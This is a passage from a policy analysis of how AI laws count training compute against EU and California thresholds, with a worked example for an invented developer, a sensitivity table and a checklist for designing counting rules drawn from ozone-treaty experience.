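One proposal is "compute accounting", which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes. The developer shows that all its workloads together add up to the full capacity of its data centres, and that none of them contributed to an undeclared model. Suppose the invented developer has 5,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, they can perform

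5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 365 × 86,400 ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

in a year. If the developer did all its training, data generation and inference in that year, it used 3.3 × 10²⁵. The other 3 × 10²⁵ could be idle time or failed experiments, but it would also be enough to train two more models like this one.

This kind of check needs records of everything the chips did, even if the law counts only part of it, so a narrow rule may save less paperwork than it seems to. The proposal relies on special hardware that can verify workloads without revealing trade secrets, but a regulator could begin with ordinary logs. The EU's AI Office has already started asking for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules for these models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*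 (2026).

### Changing one input at a time

In this case, leaving out training after pretraining matters most at the EU threshold. If a rule counts only the training of the parameters, leaving out either continued training or reinforcement learning lowers the total to 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Leaving out the synthetic data does not change whether the model crosses it.

Counting the teacher model's compute is the only choice that changes whether the student model crosses California's threshold. That compute is by far the largest item, but its size alone is a poor reason to count it, because nobody can measure how much of it carries over to the student.

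Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others the same. Totals are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10 and California's is 100.

| Change | Pretraining only | All training | Training and data | Training, data and teacher | Training, data and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | 13 | 113 | 33 |
| Pretraining doubled | 12 | 18 | 19 | 119 | 39 |
| Pretraining cut to a tenth | 0.6 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 107.6 | 27.6 |
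| Reinforcement learning cut to a tenth | 6 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 110.3 | 30.3 |
| Reinforcement learning ten times as large | 6 | 39 | 40 | 140 | 60 |
| Synthetic data ten times as costly | 6 | 12 | 22 | 122 | 42 |
| Teacher trained with a tenth as much | 6 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 33 |
| Inference five times as large | 6 | 12 | 13 | 113 | 113 |

If the developer doubles pretraining compute, the model crosses the EU threshold under every rule, even when everything else is left out. If it cuts reinforcement learning to a tenth, the result depends on whether the synthetic data is counted, and the developer could stay under the EU threshold by publishing that data. In the original case, no result would change even if the synthetic data took ten times as much compute to generate. An item's effect on the outcome depends on its size and on how close the rest of the total is to the threshold.

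If the developer cuts pretraining to a tenth, training and data come to only 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so counting inference can determine whether the model crosses the EU threshold. To push the original model over California's threshold, inference would have to exceed 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about seven times the training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported inference-to-training ratio of about four, which would bring this model's total to 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that ratio is likely to rise.

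The reinforcement learning row is the most worrying one for a pretraining-only rule. The total counted under that rule stays at 6 × 10²⁴ even when the developer does ten times as much reinforcement learning and the full training total more than triples.

### A checklist for counting rules

On this evidence, the best starting point is to count the compute used to train the model's parameters at every stage and to generate private data for that training, and to treat the teacher model and heavy inference as reasons for testing. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, also treats compute as one of several possible triggers for evaluating a model directly. Other laws will have other aims, so the questions below apply to any count. They are in this order because good records and quick corrections are of little use if the rule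 counts the wrong thing.

1. **Can people switch to something the rule leaves out?** Factories could replace CFC-113 with methyl chloroform, which the first ozone list omitted. A pretraining-only rule leaves the same opening for reinforcement learning.
2. **Does each deduction match what really disappears?** Countries deduct all their feedstock, although some of it escapes. Developers can deduct synthetic data by publishing it, although the model stays the same.
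3. **Does each exemption end unless someone justifies it again?** Critical uses of methyl bromide, which governments had to justify every year, almost vanished. Quarantine use, which they did not, continues.
4. **Does the total stay the same if the work is divided?** Four companies could each add 30 per cent to a model and nearly triple its compute, without any of them passing the EU's one-third line.
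5. **Does the rule catch harmless cases?** A small model that sorts customer complaints would count as one of the world's most advanced if it inherited its teacher's training compute.
6. **Can anyone check the figures without relying on the person who reported them?** Air measurements exposed a large gap in the reported emissions of HFC-23, but computation leaves no comparable trace.
7. **Could an ordinary error change the result?** Under the EU's margin, the invented developer could honestly report a total that does not exceed the threshold.
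8. **Who can correct the rule, and how soon?** Treaty members took 33 months to add methyl chloroform and have never limited feedstock losses. Better algorithms make a compute threshold go out of date much faster than that.
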